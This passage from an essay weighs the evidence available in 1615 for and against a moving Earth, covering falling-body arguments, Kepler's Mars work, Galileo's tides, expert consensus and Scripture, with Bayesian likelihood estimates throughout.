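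### Towers and cannons

The best-known argument from experience against a spinning Earth uses a tower. At the latitude of Pisa, the spin would carry the ground eastward at about 335 metres a second. A lead ball takes two seconds to fall 20 metres, and in that time the foot of the tower would move more than 600 metres. According to the argument, the ball should be left far behind, but it lands at the foot of the tower.

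The cannon argument is similar. A gunner fires one ball east and another west with the same charge. If the ground moves east while the balls are in the air, the gun follows the first ball and moves away from the second, so the westward shot should land much farther from the gun. Gunners found no such difference. Tycho put both arguments to Rothmann in letters he printed in 1596.

Copernicans replied that the ball already shared the Earth's motion when it left the hand or the gun, and kept that motion as it fell or flew. Versions of this reply were in print well before 1615. Copernicus wrote in 1543 that a falling body has a double motion, partly straight and partly circular. In 1576 Digges added the example of a lead weight lowered from the top of a ship's mast, which seems to move straight down although the ship also carries it forward.

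Giordano Bruno gave a sharper version in *The Ash Wednesday Supper* (1584). Two men, one on a moving ship and the other off it, drop stones from the same point in the air as the ship passes. The first man's stone lands at the foot of the mast, and the second man's falls behind. The stones start from the same place, so the difference must come from the motion the first stone shared with the ship. The Inquisition had Bruno burned in 1600, and the Church later banned his books, so few Catholics could cite him.

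Galileo published his most famous example in the *Dialogue* of 1632, too late for a reasoner in 1615. In the passage, which Graney quotes, he invites readers to go below decks with butterflies, a bowl of fish and a dripping bottle, and to notice that they can't tell from anything in the cabin whether the ship is moving steadily or standing still. But part of the idea was already in his 1613 letters on sunspots, where he wrote that a ship on a calm sea, once set moving, would go on round the globe without stopping if nothing resisted it. This contradicts Aristotle's rule that such a motion needs a continual push.

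The reply that a falling ball keeps the motion of the ground weakens the tower argument only to the extent that a person believes it. Let $s$ be their credence in it. The ball is certain to land at the foot of the tower if the Earth is at rest, and lands there with probability $s$ if the Earth spins, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a resting Earth is $1/s$. Someone who gave shared motion only 10% would get a ratio of 10 to 1, while someone who gave it 80% would get 1.25 to 1. The cannon argument relies on the same assumption, so it adds little once the tower has been counted.

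The assumption of shared motion was easy to test by dropping a stone from the mast of a fast-moving boat and seeing where it landed. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi did this on a galley in 1640, and the stone fell at the foot of the mast. People had written about such trials long before, and some had reported the opposite result. A reasoner in 1615 who couldn't get to sea could still have noticed that when a rider on a moving horse tosses a ball straight up, it comes back to the rider's hand. A credence of 60% to 90% in shared motion seems reasonable, which makes falling bodies weak evidence against the Earth's motion.

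### What shared motion does not cover

A ship on a calm sea moves in an almost straight line, but a spinning Earth carries a tower in a circle. The top of the tower is farther from the Earth's axis than the bottom and moves slightly faster. A ball dropped from the top keeps this extra speed and should land slightly east of the foot. Many people expected a moving Earth to leave the ball behind, to the west, so they were wrong about both the direction and the size of the deflection.

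At the equator, the top of a tower of height $h$ moves faster than the bottom by $2\pi h/T$, where $T$ is the length of a day. If the fall lasts a time $t$, the ball should land east of the foot by about

$$d=\frac{2\pi h}{T}\,t.$$

For a tower of 100 metres, the extra speed is 0.7 centimetres a second and the fall lasts 4.5 seconds, so $d$ is 3.3 centimetres. *Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Seventy-Seven Arguments Against the Motion of the Earth* (2010) gives this figure and adds that a full modern treatment reduces it by a third at the equator and by more elsewhere. In Bologna, where Riccioli dropped balls from a tower of about this height, the ball should land 1.6 centimetres to the east. From 20 metres, the shift is little more than a millimetre, which a slight draught or an unsteady hand could easily hide.

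A cannonball fired north from Bologna also drifts east, because the gun is farther from the Earth's axis than the target and so moves east faster. If the ball takes three seconds to travel a kilometre, it should land about 15 centimetres east of the target. Riccioli believed that the best gunners could put a shot down the muzzle of an enemy's cannon, and he argued in 1651 that they would have noticed such a drift. Church Life Journal reproduces diagrams of the tower and cannon cases that another Jesuit, Claude Dechales, published in 1674. Both men were right that a spinning Earth should deflect moving bodies, but they were wrong to treat the missing deflection as evidence, because no gunner or experimenter could have measured it. When Newton proposed a test with falling bullets in 1679, Robert Hooke tried it without success.

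Nobody is known to have made this argument in print by 1615. A reasoner who thought of it could have worked out the size of the effect using only the formula above and a rough timing of the fall. He would then have seen that the experiment could not show whether the Earth was spinning.

The effect also comes from the spin. Over the few seconds of a fall, the Earth's yearly path is almost straight, so shared motion answers the tower argument even better for the yearly motion than for the daily one. The spin still matters to heliocentrism, because if the Earth circled the Sun without spinning, the whole heaven would have to turn daily around a moving Earth. But followers of Ursus and Origanus also had to answer the tower argument, so it gives no reason to prefer their systems to Copernicus's.

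### The comet of 1577 and the missing spheres

Tycho wrote that his system conflicted with neither physics nor Scripture. It did keep the heavy Earth at rest, but it could not easily explain how the heavens moved.

The crossing paths in Tycho's system were incompatible with the solid spheres that many astronomers thought carried the planets, but Tycho also had evidence against such spheres from the bright comet of November 1577. Aristotle had placed comets in the upper air, below the Moon. A body that close should shift noticeably against the stars during a single night, as the Moon does. Tycho found that the comet shifted far less than the Moon, and Maestlin independently concluded that it was farther away. Tycho estimated that its distance grew from about 150 Earth radii to more than 1,500, while the Moon is about 60 away. The comet must therefore have passed unobstructed through the region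 where the spheres of Mercury and Venus were supposed to be.

Kepler thought this had demolished the solid spheres, and that the planets moved through the ether "just like birds in the air" (quoted in Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025)). That left the question of what kept them on their paths. Kepler drew the path Mars would follow through space if the Earth stood still, a tangle of loops that he compared to a pretzel. According to the translator William Donahue, quoted in the same source, nobody had published such a diagram before. Astronomers were used to thinking about the separate circles and had not asked what path they produced together.

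Kepler took the loops as evidence against both Ptolemy and Tycho. They are weaker evidence against Tycho than they look, because any body that circles a moving one can trace loops. Jupiter keeps its moons as it moves, so a moving Sun might carry planets in the same way. Tycho's main difficulty was explaining what made the Sun carry the planets and what carried the Sun round the Earth. Once solid spheres were abandoned, he had no candidate for either.

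The Copernican system had also lost its spheres. Neither system had a working physics of the heavens in 1600, and whichever gained one would have the advantage. While defending Tycho's priority over Ursus, Kepler wrote that two hypotheses may agree in geometry, but "in physics each will have its own peculiar additional consequence" (*Johannes Kepler*, Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008). He looked for such a consequence in his *Astronomia Nova* of 1609.

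### Eight arcminutes

Kepler began work on Mars in 1600 using Tycho's observations, the best anyone had made. Tycho's positions were rarely wrong by more than 4 arcminutes, compared with about 10 for Ptolemy and Copernicus. Tycho had also followed the planets all the way round their orbits, while earlier astronomers had observed them mainly at particular moments such as opposition.

Kepler's first model used a circle and an equant, a point inside the circle but away from its centre, from which the planet seems to move at a steady rate. The planet must therefore move faster when it is farther from the equant. In Ptolemy's theory of Mars, the Earth and the equant are equally far from the centre, on opposite sides. Kepler replaced the Earth with the Sun and let the centre lie anywhere on the line between the Sun and the equant.

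Kepler fitted the model to four oppositions, when Mars lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun. This took at least seventy rounds of calculation. Boccaletti (2001), in *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse*, gives the largest remaining error in Mars's direction from the Sun as 2 arcminutes and 12 arcseconds, about the size of the errors in the observations.

The model still gave the wrong distances. Its best fit put the centre of the circle 0.61 of the way from the Sun to the equant, but when Kepler triangulated Mars's distance from the Sun, he found that the centre had to be about halfway. Moving it there made the predicted directions wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, a quarter of the Moon's width.

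An astronomer with older observations could have ignored an error of eight arcminutes. Kepler trusted Tycho's observations, and wrote that these eight minutes had "led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy". Either the orbit was not a circle, or the equant was the wrong rule for the planet's speed, or both.

### Surveying the Earth's orbit from Mars

Astronomers observe Mars from the Earth, so an error in the Earth's path would make every calculated distance to Mars wrong. Kepler checked that path by comparing observations made 687 days apart. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit in that time, but the Earth does not, because 687 days is not a whole number of years. The line from the Sun to Mars is therefore the same at each observation and serves as a baseline. The directions of the Sun and Mars from the Earth then give the Earth's position at each date, as a surveyor finds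 his position by sighting on two landmarks.

Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho had all modelled the yearly motion of the Sun or the Earth as steady motion around an off-centre circle. Kepler found that the circle was only half as far off centre as they thought, about 0.018 of its radius instead of 0.036. The speed then had to vary to match the Sun's observed positions, with an equant on the opposite side of the centre from the Sun. The Earth's orbit therefore followed the same pattern as those of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

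Astronomers had missed this because the two versions differ in the distances but by only about an arcminute in the Sun's direction. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* likewise points out that adding an equant for the Earth made no appreciable difference to the Sun's positions.

The pattern leads to a simple rule. Let the circle have radius $a$, with the Sun and the equant each a distance $ea$ from the centre. At its closest to the Sun, the planet is $a(1-e)$ from the Sun and $a(1+e)$ from the equant. At its farthest, these distances are reversed. The planet's speed at these two points is proportional to its distance from the equant, so

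$$\frac{v_{\text{near}}}{v_{\text{far}}}=\frac{1+e}{1-e}=\frac{r_{\text{far}}}{r_{\text{near}}}.$$

At its closest and farthest points from the Sun, a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. The Earth's orbit has an eccentricity $e$ of 0.018, so the Earth moves about 4% faster at its closest point than at its farthest. For Mars, $e$ is about 0.093 and the difference is about 20%.

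Kepler then extended the inverse rule to the whole orbit, although it is exact only at the nearest and farthest points. To find how long a planet takes to cover part of its orbit, he divided half the circle into 180 arcs of one degree and added up their distances from the Sun. This was laborious, so he used the area between the arc and the Sun instead. The result was a better rule, the area rule, by which a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Boccaletti reports that, for the Earth, it worked to within 34 arcseconds.

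When Kepler put Mars on a circular orbit, the 8-arcminute error came back. The planet in his model moved too fast near the two ends of its orbit and too slowly along the sides, so he narrowed the sides. He first tried an egg-shaped curve, but it produced errors of about the same size in the opposite direction, so the true path had to lie halfway between this curve and the circle. He eventually found an ellipse that fits and obeys the area rule, with the Sun at one focus. It is only 0.4% narrower than it is long.

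Kepler's calculations were much more accurate than the old tables. Wisdom Homeschooling's *Brahe and Kepler* quotes Kepler as saying that the error for Mars in August and September 1593 had been a little under five degrees, and that his new calculation eliminated it.

### A force from the Sun

Kepler wanted to know why a planet speeds up as it approaches the Sun. He proposed that the Sun turns on its axis and sends out something that sweeps the planets around, more weakly at greater distances. *An "Immaterial Species"*, from Kepler's Discovery, describes how he compared this influence to light and magnetism. William Gilbert, an English physician, had shown in 1600 that the Earth is a magnet, so it did not seem strange that the Sun might be one too. Observations of sunspots confirmed in 1613 that the Sun turns, but they did not show that its turning moves the planets.

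The proposal that the Sun moves the planets gave Copernicus's system the physical cause it had lacked. It also made the Earth's uneven speed important, because if the Earth is a planet, its speed should follow the same rule as the others. On Tycho's view, it is a coincidence that the rule for the five planets the Sun moves also governs the Sun's own motion round the Earth.

This supports Copernicus less if Kepler made up the rule to fit the facts, as he largely did with the ellipse. He worked out elaborate physical causes for the egg-shaped curve, gave them up when the curve failed, and then found causes for the ellipse. Voelkel (2001), in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, adds that Kepler's friend David Fabricius, a pastor and astronomer, produced an apparently indistinguishable ellipse from steady circular motions alone. Kepler attacked it fiercely and broke off the correspondence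 because it threatened his claim that only physics could find the right orbit.

In 1596 Kepler proposed that a force from the Sun explains the planets' uneven speeds. The Earth seemed to be an exception, because every astronomer gave it a steady speed. Four years later he checked Tycho's observations and found that the Earth's speed varies too. Voelkel recounts that this was among the first successes of Kepler's work on Mars, well before he found the ellipse. The observations could have contradicted his proposal, but they matched what one would expect if the Earth moves.

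### How a follower of Tycho could reply

A follower of Tycho could keep every number in Kepler's book. He could have the planets move in ellipses round the Sun while the Sun moves in an ellipse round the Earth, going faster when it is nearer. Each planet would then have the same direction and distance from the Earth as in Kepler's system. He could also say that uneven speed is a general rule for everything in the heavens, including the Moon, so it should be no surprise in the Sun.

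This is a good reply, but it was made after the result was known. Tycho had the best solar observations in the world and still used a steady speed for the Sun. Before Kepler checked, a reader might have given the result a 90% chance if the Sun moves the Earth along with the other planets. If the Sun circles the Earth, he might have given it a 30% to 60% chance, depending on how seriously he took the comparison with the Moon. On those estimates, the result favours Copernicus over Tycho by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

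Kepler's account of what moves the planets may add a little support for a moving Earth. He argued that if the Sun moves the five planets, it probably moves the Earth as well. Otherwise the Earth would have to move a Sun more than a hundred times its bulk, along with everything the Sun carries. The argument is appealing, but Kepler's force was largely a guess. He shared Aristotle's belief that a body stops when nothing pushes it, so the force had to push the planets constantly. Someone who doubted that the Sun moves anything could reasonably ignore the argument.

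In 1655 the astronomer Giovanni Cassini used the church of San Petronio in Bologna as a solar observatory and confirmed that Kepler was right about the Earth–Sun distance. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) reports that Copernicans commonly took this to show that the Earth is a planet. But the distance is the same whichever body moves, so a follower of Tycho could accept Cassini's result and still give the reply above.

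### Why so few people used Kepler's argument

*Astronomia Nova* was very hard to read. Boccaletti quotes the historian Otto Neugebauer, who found an enormous number of small computing errors in Kepler's writings, along with unexplained changes in the figures and references to observations that nobody else could see. Neugebauer did not blame Kepler's contemporaries for reacting differently from modern readers. Tycho's son-in-law, Franz Tengnagel, had also obtained the right to add a preface, in which he warned readers not to be confused by Kepler's departures from Tycho, especially in physics.

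Many astronomers also thought that physics had no place in calculating planetary positions. Johannes Praetorius, a German mathematician, said Kepler's first book was of almost no use to astronomers. Longomontanus urged Kepler to give up his physical approach. Such readers thought it was a mistake in method to argue for the Earth's motion from the cause of its speed, regardless of the figures.

Galileo didn't use the argument, though one might expect him to have welcomed it. He knew about the ellipses by 1612, when his friend Federico Cesi mentioned them in a letter. We don't know for certain why he ignored them, but his attachment to circles is a likely reason, since he still maintained in 1632 that natural motion is circular.

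An ideal reasoner would still have considered the book, which had been in print for six years by 1615. It contained the best physical evidence then available that the Earth is a planet. The evidence was modest, and an astronomer who knew only Galileo's arguments would have missed it.

### Galileo's tides

Galileo thought he had a better physical argument. He set it out in a discourse on the tides, addressed to Cardinal Alessandro Orsini and dated 8 January 1616.

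The argument combines the Earth's daily spin with its yearly motion around the Sun. At midnight, when a place on the Earth's surface faces away from the Sun, the spin carries it in the same direction as the yearly motion. At noon the spin carries it the opposite way. If the yearly motion has speed $V$ and the spin has speed $v$, the place moves at $V+v$ at midnight and $V-v$ at noon. With the Sun at the distance Tycho accepted, a point on the equator would slow from about 1.9 kilometres a second to 1.0 and speed up again every day. Galileo compared the sea to the water in a barge, which piles up at one end when the barge changes speed.

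If Galileo's theory of the tides had worked, it would have been better evidence than anything the telescope had shown. The mechanism needs both the Earth's spin and its yearly motion, so it would have counted against Tycho, who rejected both, and against Ursus and Origanus, who accepted only the spin.

But Galileo's theory fitted the tides badly. The speed of a point on the Earth's surface rises and falls once a day, which suggests one high tide a day, while most coasts have two. Galileo answered that the length and depth of each sea change the rhythm. That might explain the tides in one harbour, but it doesn't explain why tides come about fifty minutes later each day, as the Moon does, or why they are largest near new and full Moon. Sailors and scholars had known of these connections to the Moon since antiquity, and Kepler had already suggested in *Astronomia Nova* that the Moon attracts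 the sea.

Galileo's explanation of the tides also conflicts with the reply to the tower argument. During a single day, the Earth's yearly motion is nearly straight and steady. If steady motion makes no difference to the butterflies in a ship's cabin, it should make none to the sea. The Earth's spin is steady too, so it should not make the water slosh back and forth either. A reader who defended the moving Earth by appealing to shared motion therefore had good reason to reject Galileo's explanation.

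*The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* quotes Einstein as saying that Galileo's longing for a mechanical proof of the Earth's motion misled him. The faults in Galileo's argument from the tides were visible in 1616, without any later physics. Tides occur in every system, and they follow the Moon in a way that Galileo could not explain, so they should have left the odds between Copernicus and his rivals almost unchanged. Galileo's discourse on the tides also came eight days after the end of 1615, but excluding it barely weakens the case for a moving Earth.

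## How much evidence was the consensus itself?

Most people in 1615 could not judge Kepler's ellipse or Tycho's star sizes for themselves, but they could ask what the experts believed. Nearly all the experts believed that the Earth does not circle the Sun. Even someone who could follow the arguments had to decide whether this agreement was a further reason to doubt Copernicus.

Three kinds of experts had opinions worth considering. Mathematical astronomers predicted where the planets would appear. Natural philosophers taught Aristotle's account of why things move. Theologians interpreted the Bible, which mentions the Sun's motion several times.

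### The astronomers

The historian Robert Westman counted ten people who accepted Copernicus's system as physically true before 1600: Galileo, Kepler, Maestlin, Rothmann, Digges, Bruno, Stevin, Copernicus's pupil Georg Joachim Rheticus, the English mathematician Thomas Harriot and the Spanish friar Diego de Zúñiga. *Copernicus' First Friends* (Tredwell and Barker 2004) revises this list, removing Harriot, who never published his astronomy, and adding the physician and geographer Gemma Frisius and, as a probable case, William Gilbert. Its abstract puts the total up to 1609–10 at probably no more than a dozen.

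Some of the ten did not stay convinced. Rothmann seems to have moved to a system like Tycho's around 1590. Zúñiga endorsed the Earth's motion in 1584 but rejected it in 1596, partly because he thought a moving Earth would leave birds and clouds behind. Rheticus published the first account of Copernicus's system in 1540 and never defended it in print again. By 1615 only Galileo, Kepler, Maestlin, Harriot and Stevin were still alive.

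Nobody has a matching count of the astronomers who rejected the Earth's motion, and some who appear to have rejected it never gave an opinion. Others made their views clear. At Wittenberg, Reinhold, who computed the Prutenic tables, showed no interest in a central Sun, and his successor Peucer taught mathematical, physical and religious arguments against a moving Earth.

The Jesuits had the best-organised group of astronomers in Catholic Europe, and they were changing their minds about the planets. Carolino reports in *The Jesuit Censorship of Tycho Brahe* that most Jesuit astronomers took Clavius's 1611 remark about rearranging the heavens as permission to move from Ptolemy to Tycho. Locher and Scheiner wrote in their 1614 book that all astronomers were certain that Venus circles the Sun. But the move was incomplete in 1615. The Jesuit telescope-maker Lembo was still trying to fit the new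 discoveries into Ptolemy's system, and the first Jesuit book to endorse Tycho's system appeared only in 1620.

Vanin (2026), in *The Tychonic System*, argues that Tycho had little real support. He finds almost no one outside the Jesuit order who adopted Tycho's system, and thinks the Jesuits did so only because the Church banned heliocentrism in 1616. The second claim is doubtful because Jesuits were teaching Tycho's system in Mainz by 1611 and in Milan by 1612. The first claim is stronger, but Vanin leaves out Longomontanus because his Earth spun, even though it stayed at the centre of the universe and did not circle the Sun. Vanin's evidence shows that astronomers had not united behind Tycho, but not that they preferred Copernicus.

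Astronomers did not agree on which system was right. In 1597 the German astronomer Helisaeus Roeslin published a book comparing five: Ptolemy's, Copernicus's, Tycho's, Ursus's and his own. Only Copernicus's has the Earth circling the Sun. The consensus was that the Earth does not circle the Sun, but the astronomers who shared it disagreed about almost everything else, including whether the Earth spins.

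### The philosophers and theologians

Natural philosophers were more united, because most of them taught the same books by Aristotle. Bruno and Gilbert were exceptions, but Bruno's agreement added almost nothing to the evidence that the Earth moves. In one of his schemes, the Earth and Mercury stay on opposite sides of the same circle. As Tredwell and Barker point out, Mercury would then always be in line with the Sun, and nobody could ever see it to one side.

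The groups also borrowed arguments from one another. At a breakfast with the Medici in Pisa in late 1613, the philosopher Cosimo Boscaglia argued that the Earth could not move because this would contradict the Bible. A listener who counted his objection as a philosopher's, separate from those of the theologians, would have counted the same reason twice.

Most theologians read the Bible as placing a motionless Earth at the centre. A few clergymen disagreed. Zúñiga had defended the Earth's motion in a commentary on the Book of Job, and Foscarini published an attempt to reconcile Copernicus with Scripture in 1615.

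### Eighteen against two

Suppose that 20 astronomers consider whether the Earth moves, and that each is right about such questions 70% of the time. Eighteen say that it rests and two that it moves. If each reached his opinion independently, every vote for rest multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and every vote for motion divides them by the same amount. Two votes on each side cancel, which leaves sixteen:

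$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{18-2}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{16}\approx 770{,}000.$$

The split favours a resting Earth by about 770,000 to 1, more than enough to overwhelm every other piece of evidence from 1615.

Now suppose that all twenty astronomers learned one argument from the same textbook, and that it has a 70% chance of reaching the true conclusion. Each astronomer has a 90% chance of repeating that conclusion and a 10% chance of contradicting it, depending only on his temperament. A split of 18 to 2 then shows only which conclusion the argument reaches, so it favours a resting Earth by 7 to 3. A split of 180 to 20 would favour it by the same odds.

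The number of independent opinions therefore matters far more than the number of people. The table shows the odds in favour of the majority's answer for different values of the number of independent opinions supporting it minus the number opposing it.

| Independent opinions in the majority's favour | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
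| 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 16 | 660 to 1 | 770,000 to 1 |

The experts of 1615 were far from independent. The philosophers had learned their physics from Aristotle. Locher took the star-size argument from Tycho and cited him by book and page, according to Church Life Journal. The Copernicans were not independent either. Maestlin taught Kepler, Digges translated Copernicus, and several of the advantages that Rheticus listed in 1540 reappear in Stevin's book more than sixty years later. Two to four independent opinions in favour of a stationary Earth seems a fair estimate for the whole learned world.

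The reliability of each opinion is also hard to estimate. Astronomers had a long record of predicting the planets' positions, but those predictions were the same whether or not the Earth moved. On questions closer to this one, the experts' recent record was poor. Since the 1570s they had had to give up the accepted views of where comets are, whether the heavens change and what Venus circles. A reader in 1615 knew this, which was a reason to prefer the 60% column. Someone who knew only what the experts thought might then have favoured a resting Earth by between 2 and 5 to 1, or by up to 30 to 1 if he trusted them more.

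### Counting an argument twice

A reader who had already weighed the experts' arguments was in a different position. Let $A$ be those arguments and $V$ the experts' verdict. If the experts had nothing else to go on, the verdict was equally probable whether the Earth moved or not, once the arguments were known:

$$P(V\mid A,\ \text{Earth rests})=P(V\mid A,\ \text{Earth moves}).$$

The likelihood ratio of the verdict is then 1. Someone who had studied the sizes of the stars and decided they favoured Tycho by 4 to 1 should not have raised those odds to 20 to 1 on learning that Locher found the same argument convincing.

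The verdict still had some value as a check. If a customer adds up a restaurant bill and the waiter gets a different total, the customer learns that one of them has made a mistake. Similarly, a reader who thought the case for a moving Earth was strong should have wondered why so many competent astronomers disagreed. They might have noticed a weakness he had missed, or known something that was not in print. Tycho, for example, knew better than any of his readers how far to trust his instruments.

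The two men best placed to judge Tycho Brahe's observations were Tycho, who held that the Earth is at rest, and Kepler, who concluded that it moves. For a reader who had already weighed the arguments carefully, the consensus probably multiplied the odds of a resting Earth by between 1 and 2.

### Should an outsider simply defer?

Philosophers disagree about whether an outsider should weigh the experts' arguments. Some hold that an expert's verdict should replace the outsider's own reasons, a view called preemption. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and an outsider 60%, independently of each other. On a yes-or-no question, only the expert is right in 36% of cases, and only the outsider in 6%. So when they disagree, the expert is right six times out of seven. An outsider who sometimes follows his own judgement will do worse than one who always defers, unless he can tell which cases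 the expert gets wrong.

Others hold that the outsider should use all his evidence, including his own opinion. In this example, his confidence in the expert's answer should fall from 90% to about 86% when he disagrees with it and rise to about 93% when he agrees. He should accept the expert's answer either way, so in ordinary cases the two views lead to nearly the same conclusion.

The two views give different answers when an expert says something that the outsider has strong reason to think false. Critics of preemption argue that someone who has set his own reasons aside can no longer recognise when an expert has gone badly wrong, and that he needs reasons of his own to choose which expert to trust. Defenders reply that such reasons can show that a person is not an expert on the question, and that outsiders who look for exceptions tend to find one whenever they dislike the expert's verdict.

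In 1615 it was hard to know which experts to trust. Whether the Earth moves was partly a question about the planets, partly about heavy bodies and, for many people, partly about Scripture, and no group had a proven record on all three. A merchant who could not follow the geometry still had good reason to go along with the majority, since he had nothing better to go on. Kepler had much less reason to, because he was at least as expert as the people he would have deferred to.

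### Scripture as testimony

Almost everyone in the dispute, including Galileo in his public writings, accepted the Bible as testimony that could not be wrong. They disagreed about whether it was meant to describe the heavens.

Let $t$ be a reader's credence that the biblical writers meant their remarks about the Sun's motion as astronomy. If they did, the Earth does not circle the Sun. If they were using everyday language, they would have written the same words in either case. The passages are therefore certain if the Earth rests and have a probability of $1-t$ if it moves, which gives a likelihood ratio of

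$$\frac{1}{1-t}$$

in favour of a resting Earth. For a reader who set $t$ at 90%, this was 10 to 1. For one who set it at 10%, it was only 1.1 to 1.

Galileo argued for a low $t$ in a 1615 letter to Christina of Lorraine, the mother of the Grand Duke of Tuscany. The letter circulated in manuscript. He pointed out that the Bible gives God hands, feet and eyes, which no theologian took literally, and that the sacred writers adapted their words to ordinary people. Even Copernicus wrote of sunrise and sunset. Galileo also repeated a remark he credited to a cardinal, that the Holy Spirit teaches "how one goes to heaven, not how heaven goes".

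These were good reasons, though they were not new. Augustine had used similar principles twelve centuries earlier, and Rothmann, Zúñiga and Kepler had applied them to the Earth's motion.

Galileo then tried to show that the Bible fits Copernicus's system better than Ptolemy's. In the Book of Joshua, God makes the Sun stand still to lengthen a day of battle. Galileo suggested that the Sun's rotation drives the motions of all the planets, so stopping it would stop the Earth and prolong the day. *Galileo and the Church*, from the podcast Opinionated History of Mathematics, calls this a terrible argument, because Galileo later wrote that a sudden stop would throw down mountains and cities. A believer could answer that a God who stops the Earth can also hold the mountains in place. But if the passage can be made to fit either system, it is not evidence for one over the other.

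### Bellarmine's standard of proof

Cardinal Bellarmine made the case for a high $t$ in his reply to Foscarini of 12 April 1615. INTERS's *At the Roots of the 1616 Decree* explains that the Inquisition was already examining Foscarini's book and an anonymous theologian had listed points to censure. The full reply is in INTERS's *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo's Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*.

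Bellarmine saw no danger in accounting for the appearances by supposing that the Earth moves, but he thought it dangerous to assert that it really does. The Council of Trent had forbidden interpretations of Scripture that went against the common agreement of the Church Fathers, and he wrote that the Fathers and modern commentators all took Scripture to say that the Sun circles the Earth. He rejected the reply that astronomy is not a matter of faith. Denying that Abraham had two sons would be heresy, he wrote, however unimportant the subject, because the Holy Spirit had said that he did.

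Bellarmine accepted that if someone truly demonstrated that the Earth circles the Sun, theologians would have to admit that they had misunderstood the scriptural passages. But he doubted that such a demonstration existed, and he held that "in case of doubt one must not abandon the Holy Scripture" as the Fathers had interpreted it.

He was right that accounting for the appearances does not prove a system true, since Tycho's system accounted for them as well as Copernicus's did. But his standard was for deciding when to reinterpret the Bible, and it does not settle how probable the Earth's motion was. A jury that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt will acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty. Similarly, a theologian could have thought the Earth's motion 70% probable and still kept the traditional reading. He also applied the standard to only one side, since nobody had demonstrated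 that the Earth rests.

The agreement of the Fathers was weak evidence about whether the Earth moves. Hardly anyone in their time believed that it did, so they would have read the passages the same way in either case. Bellarmine also cited Solomon, the traditional author of the verse about the Sun rising and hastening back to its place. He argued that so wise a man, taught by God, was unlikely to have contradicted a demonstrable truth. This argument too depends on whether Solomon meant the verse as astronomy.

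Bellarmine foresaw the objection that Solomon was describing how things look, as a traveller does when he says the shore is moving away from his ship. He answered that the traveller knows the ship is moving and corrects the error, while a wise man on Earth clearly experiences that the Earth stands still. But steady motion feels the same as rest to someone in a ship's cabin, so this experience is hardly evidence that the Earth is at rest.

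Theologians sometimes drew different astronomy from the same text. In lectures at Louvain in the early 1570s, Bellarmine himself had taught that the stars move through a fluid heaven like birds through the air. Carolino traces this view to Bellarmine's study of the creation story in Genesis. Another Jesuit, Luis de Molina, found the same three heavens in Scripture but filled the middle one with incorruptible orbs made of water. A devout reader who respected the reasons on both sides might have set $t$ between 20% and 50%, which favours a resting Earth by between 1.25 to 1 and 2 to 1. A reader who did not regard the Bible as an authority on nature would have stayed near 1 to 1.

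### Ingoli and the consultants

Ingoli's essay of January 1616 contained thirteen mathematical arguments against Copernicus, five physical ones and four theological ones. In one of the theological arguments, Ingoli placed hell at the centre of the universe because that is the farthest place from heaven. In another, he cited a hymn for Tuesday evenings that thanks God for making the Earth immovable. He asked Galileo to answer the weightier mathematical and physical arguments and did not press him on the others.

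The scientific arguments were uneven. In one, Ingoli compared the Earth to the lumps of dirt that collect in the middle of a sieve when someone turns it to clean wheat. In another, he claimed that a Sun at the centre of the universe should show a larger parallax than the Moon when both are seen from different places on Earth. As *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* explains, he had confused distance from the stars with distance from the observer. His best argument, about the sizes of the stars, came from Tycho. The essay contained no new observations, so a reader who knew Tycho's letters would have learned little about the sky from it.

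On 19 February 1616, the Inquisition sent its consultants two propositions. The first was that the Sun is the centre of the world and does not move from place to place. The second was that the Earth is not the centre and moves, both as a whole and with a daily motion. The Vatican Observatory records that the consultants agreed unanimously by 23 February and that eleven of them signed the finding the next day. They called the first proposition formally heretical and "foolish and absurd in philosophy", which then included natural science. They gave the second the same verdict in philosophy but called it "at least erroneous in faith".

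Historians have disagreed about a punctuation mark in this finding. Many printed versions have a comma, or nothing, between the philosophical verdict on the first proposition and the theological one, so a reader can take the conflict with Scripture as the reason for both. Graney (2014), in *The Inquisition's Semicolon*, reproduces the original document and argues that the mark is a semicolon, so only the charge of heresy rests on Scripture. He takes the philosophical verdict as a sign that the scientific case against Copernicus, especially the argument from the sizes of the stars, influenced the consultants.

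The semicolon is good evidence that the consultants gave two verdicts, but not that they made two separate inquiries. They took less than a week and gave no scientific reasons. Gabor (2016) writes in *Heliocentrism Condemned* that they thought the answer was obvious, and INTERS's *Galileo, for Copernicanism and for the Church* describes them as competent in theology but not in science.

Finocchiaro thinks the Inquisition probably commissioned Ingoli's essay, and that the essay was the main direct basis for the finding. If so, science did play a part in the condemnation, as Graney argues. But the consultants' eleven signatures would then add nothing to the evidence, because the consultants relied on Ingoli, who relied on Tycho. The finding also came eight weeks after the end of 1615, though an earlier one would have been no stronger as evidence.

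### What silence shows

The consensus may have looked stronger than it was because some people were afraid to disagree. On 16 May 1615 Piero Dini, a churchman in Rome, wrote to his friend Galileo that many Jesuits shared the Copernican opinion but kept silent. Vanin quotes this letter and later reports that Clavius and Scheiner were private Copernicans.

The later reports are weak. One is a guess Descartes made about Scheiner in 1634, after reading Scheiner's book on sunspots. Another is a remark about Clavius by the Jesuit Athanasius Kircher, who was a child when Clavius died. Dini's letter is better evidence because he knew people in Rome at the time, but he named nobody and was writing to a friend who would have been glad to hear it.

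Silence can still mislead even if Dini exaggerated. Suppose 40% of Jesuit astronomers favoured Copernicus. If they could speak freely, the chance that ten of them, picked at random, would all decline to support him would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Their silence would be strong evidence that support was much lower. If their superiors would punish anyone who spoke up, all ten would probably keep silent whatever they believed, and an outsider could learn almost nothing from their silence.

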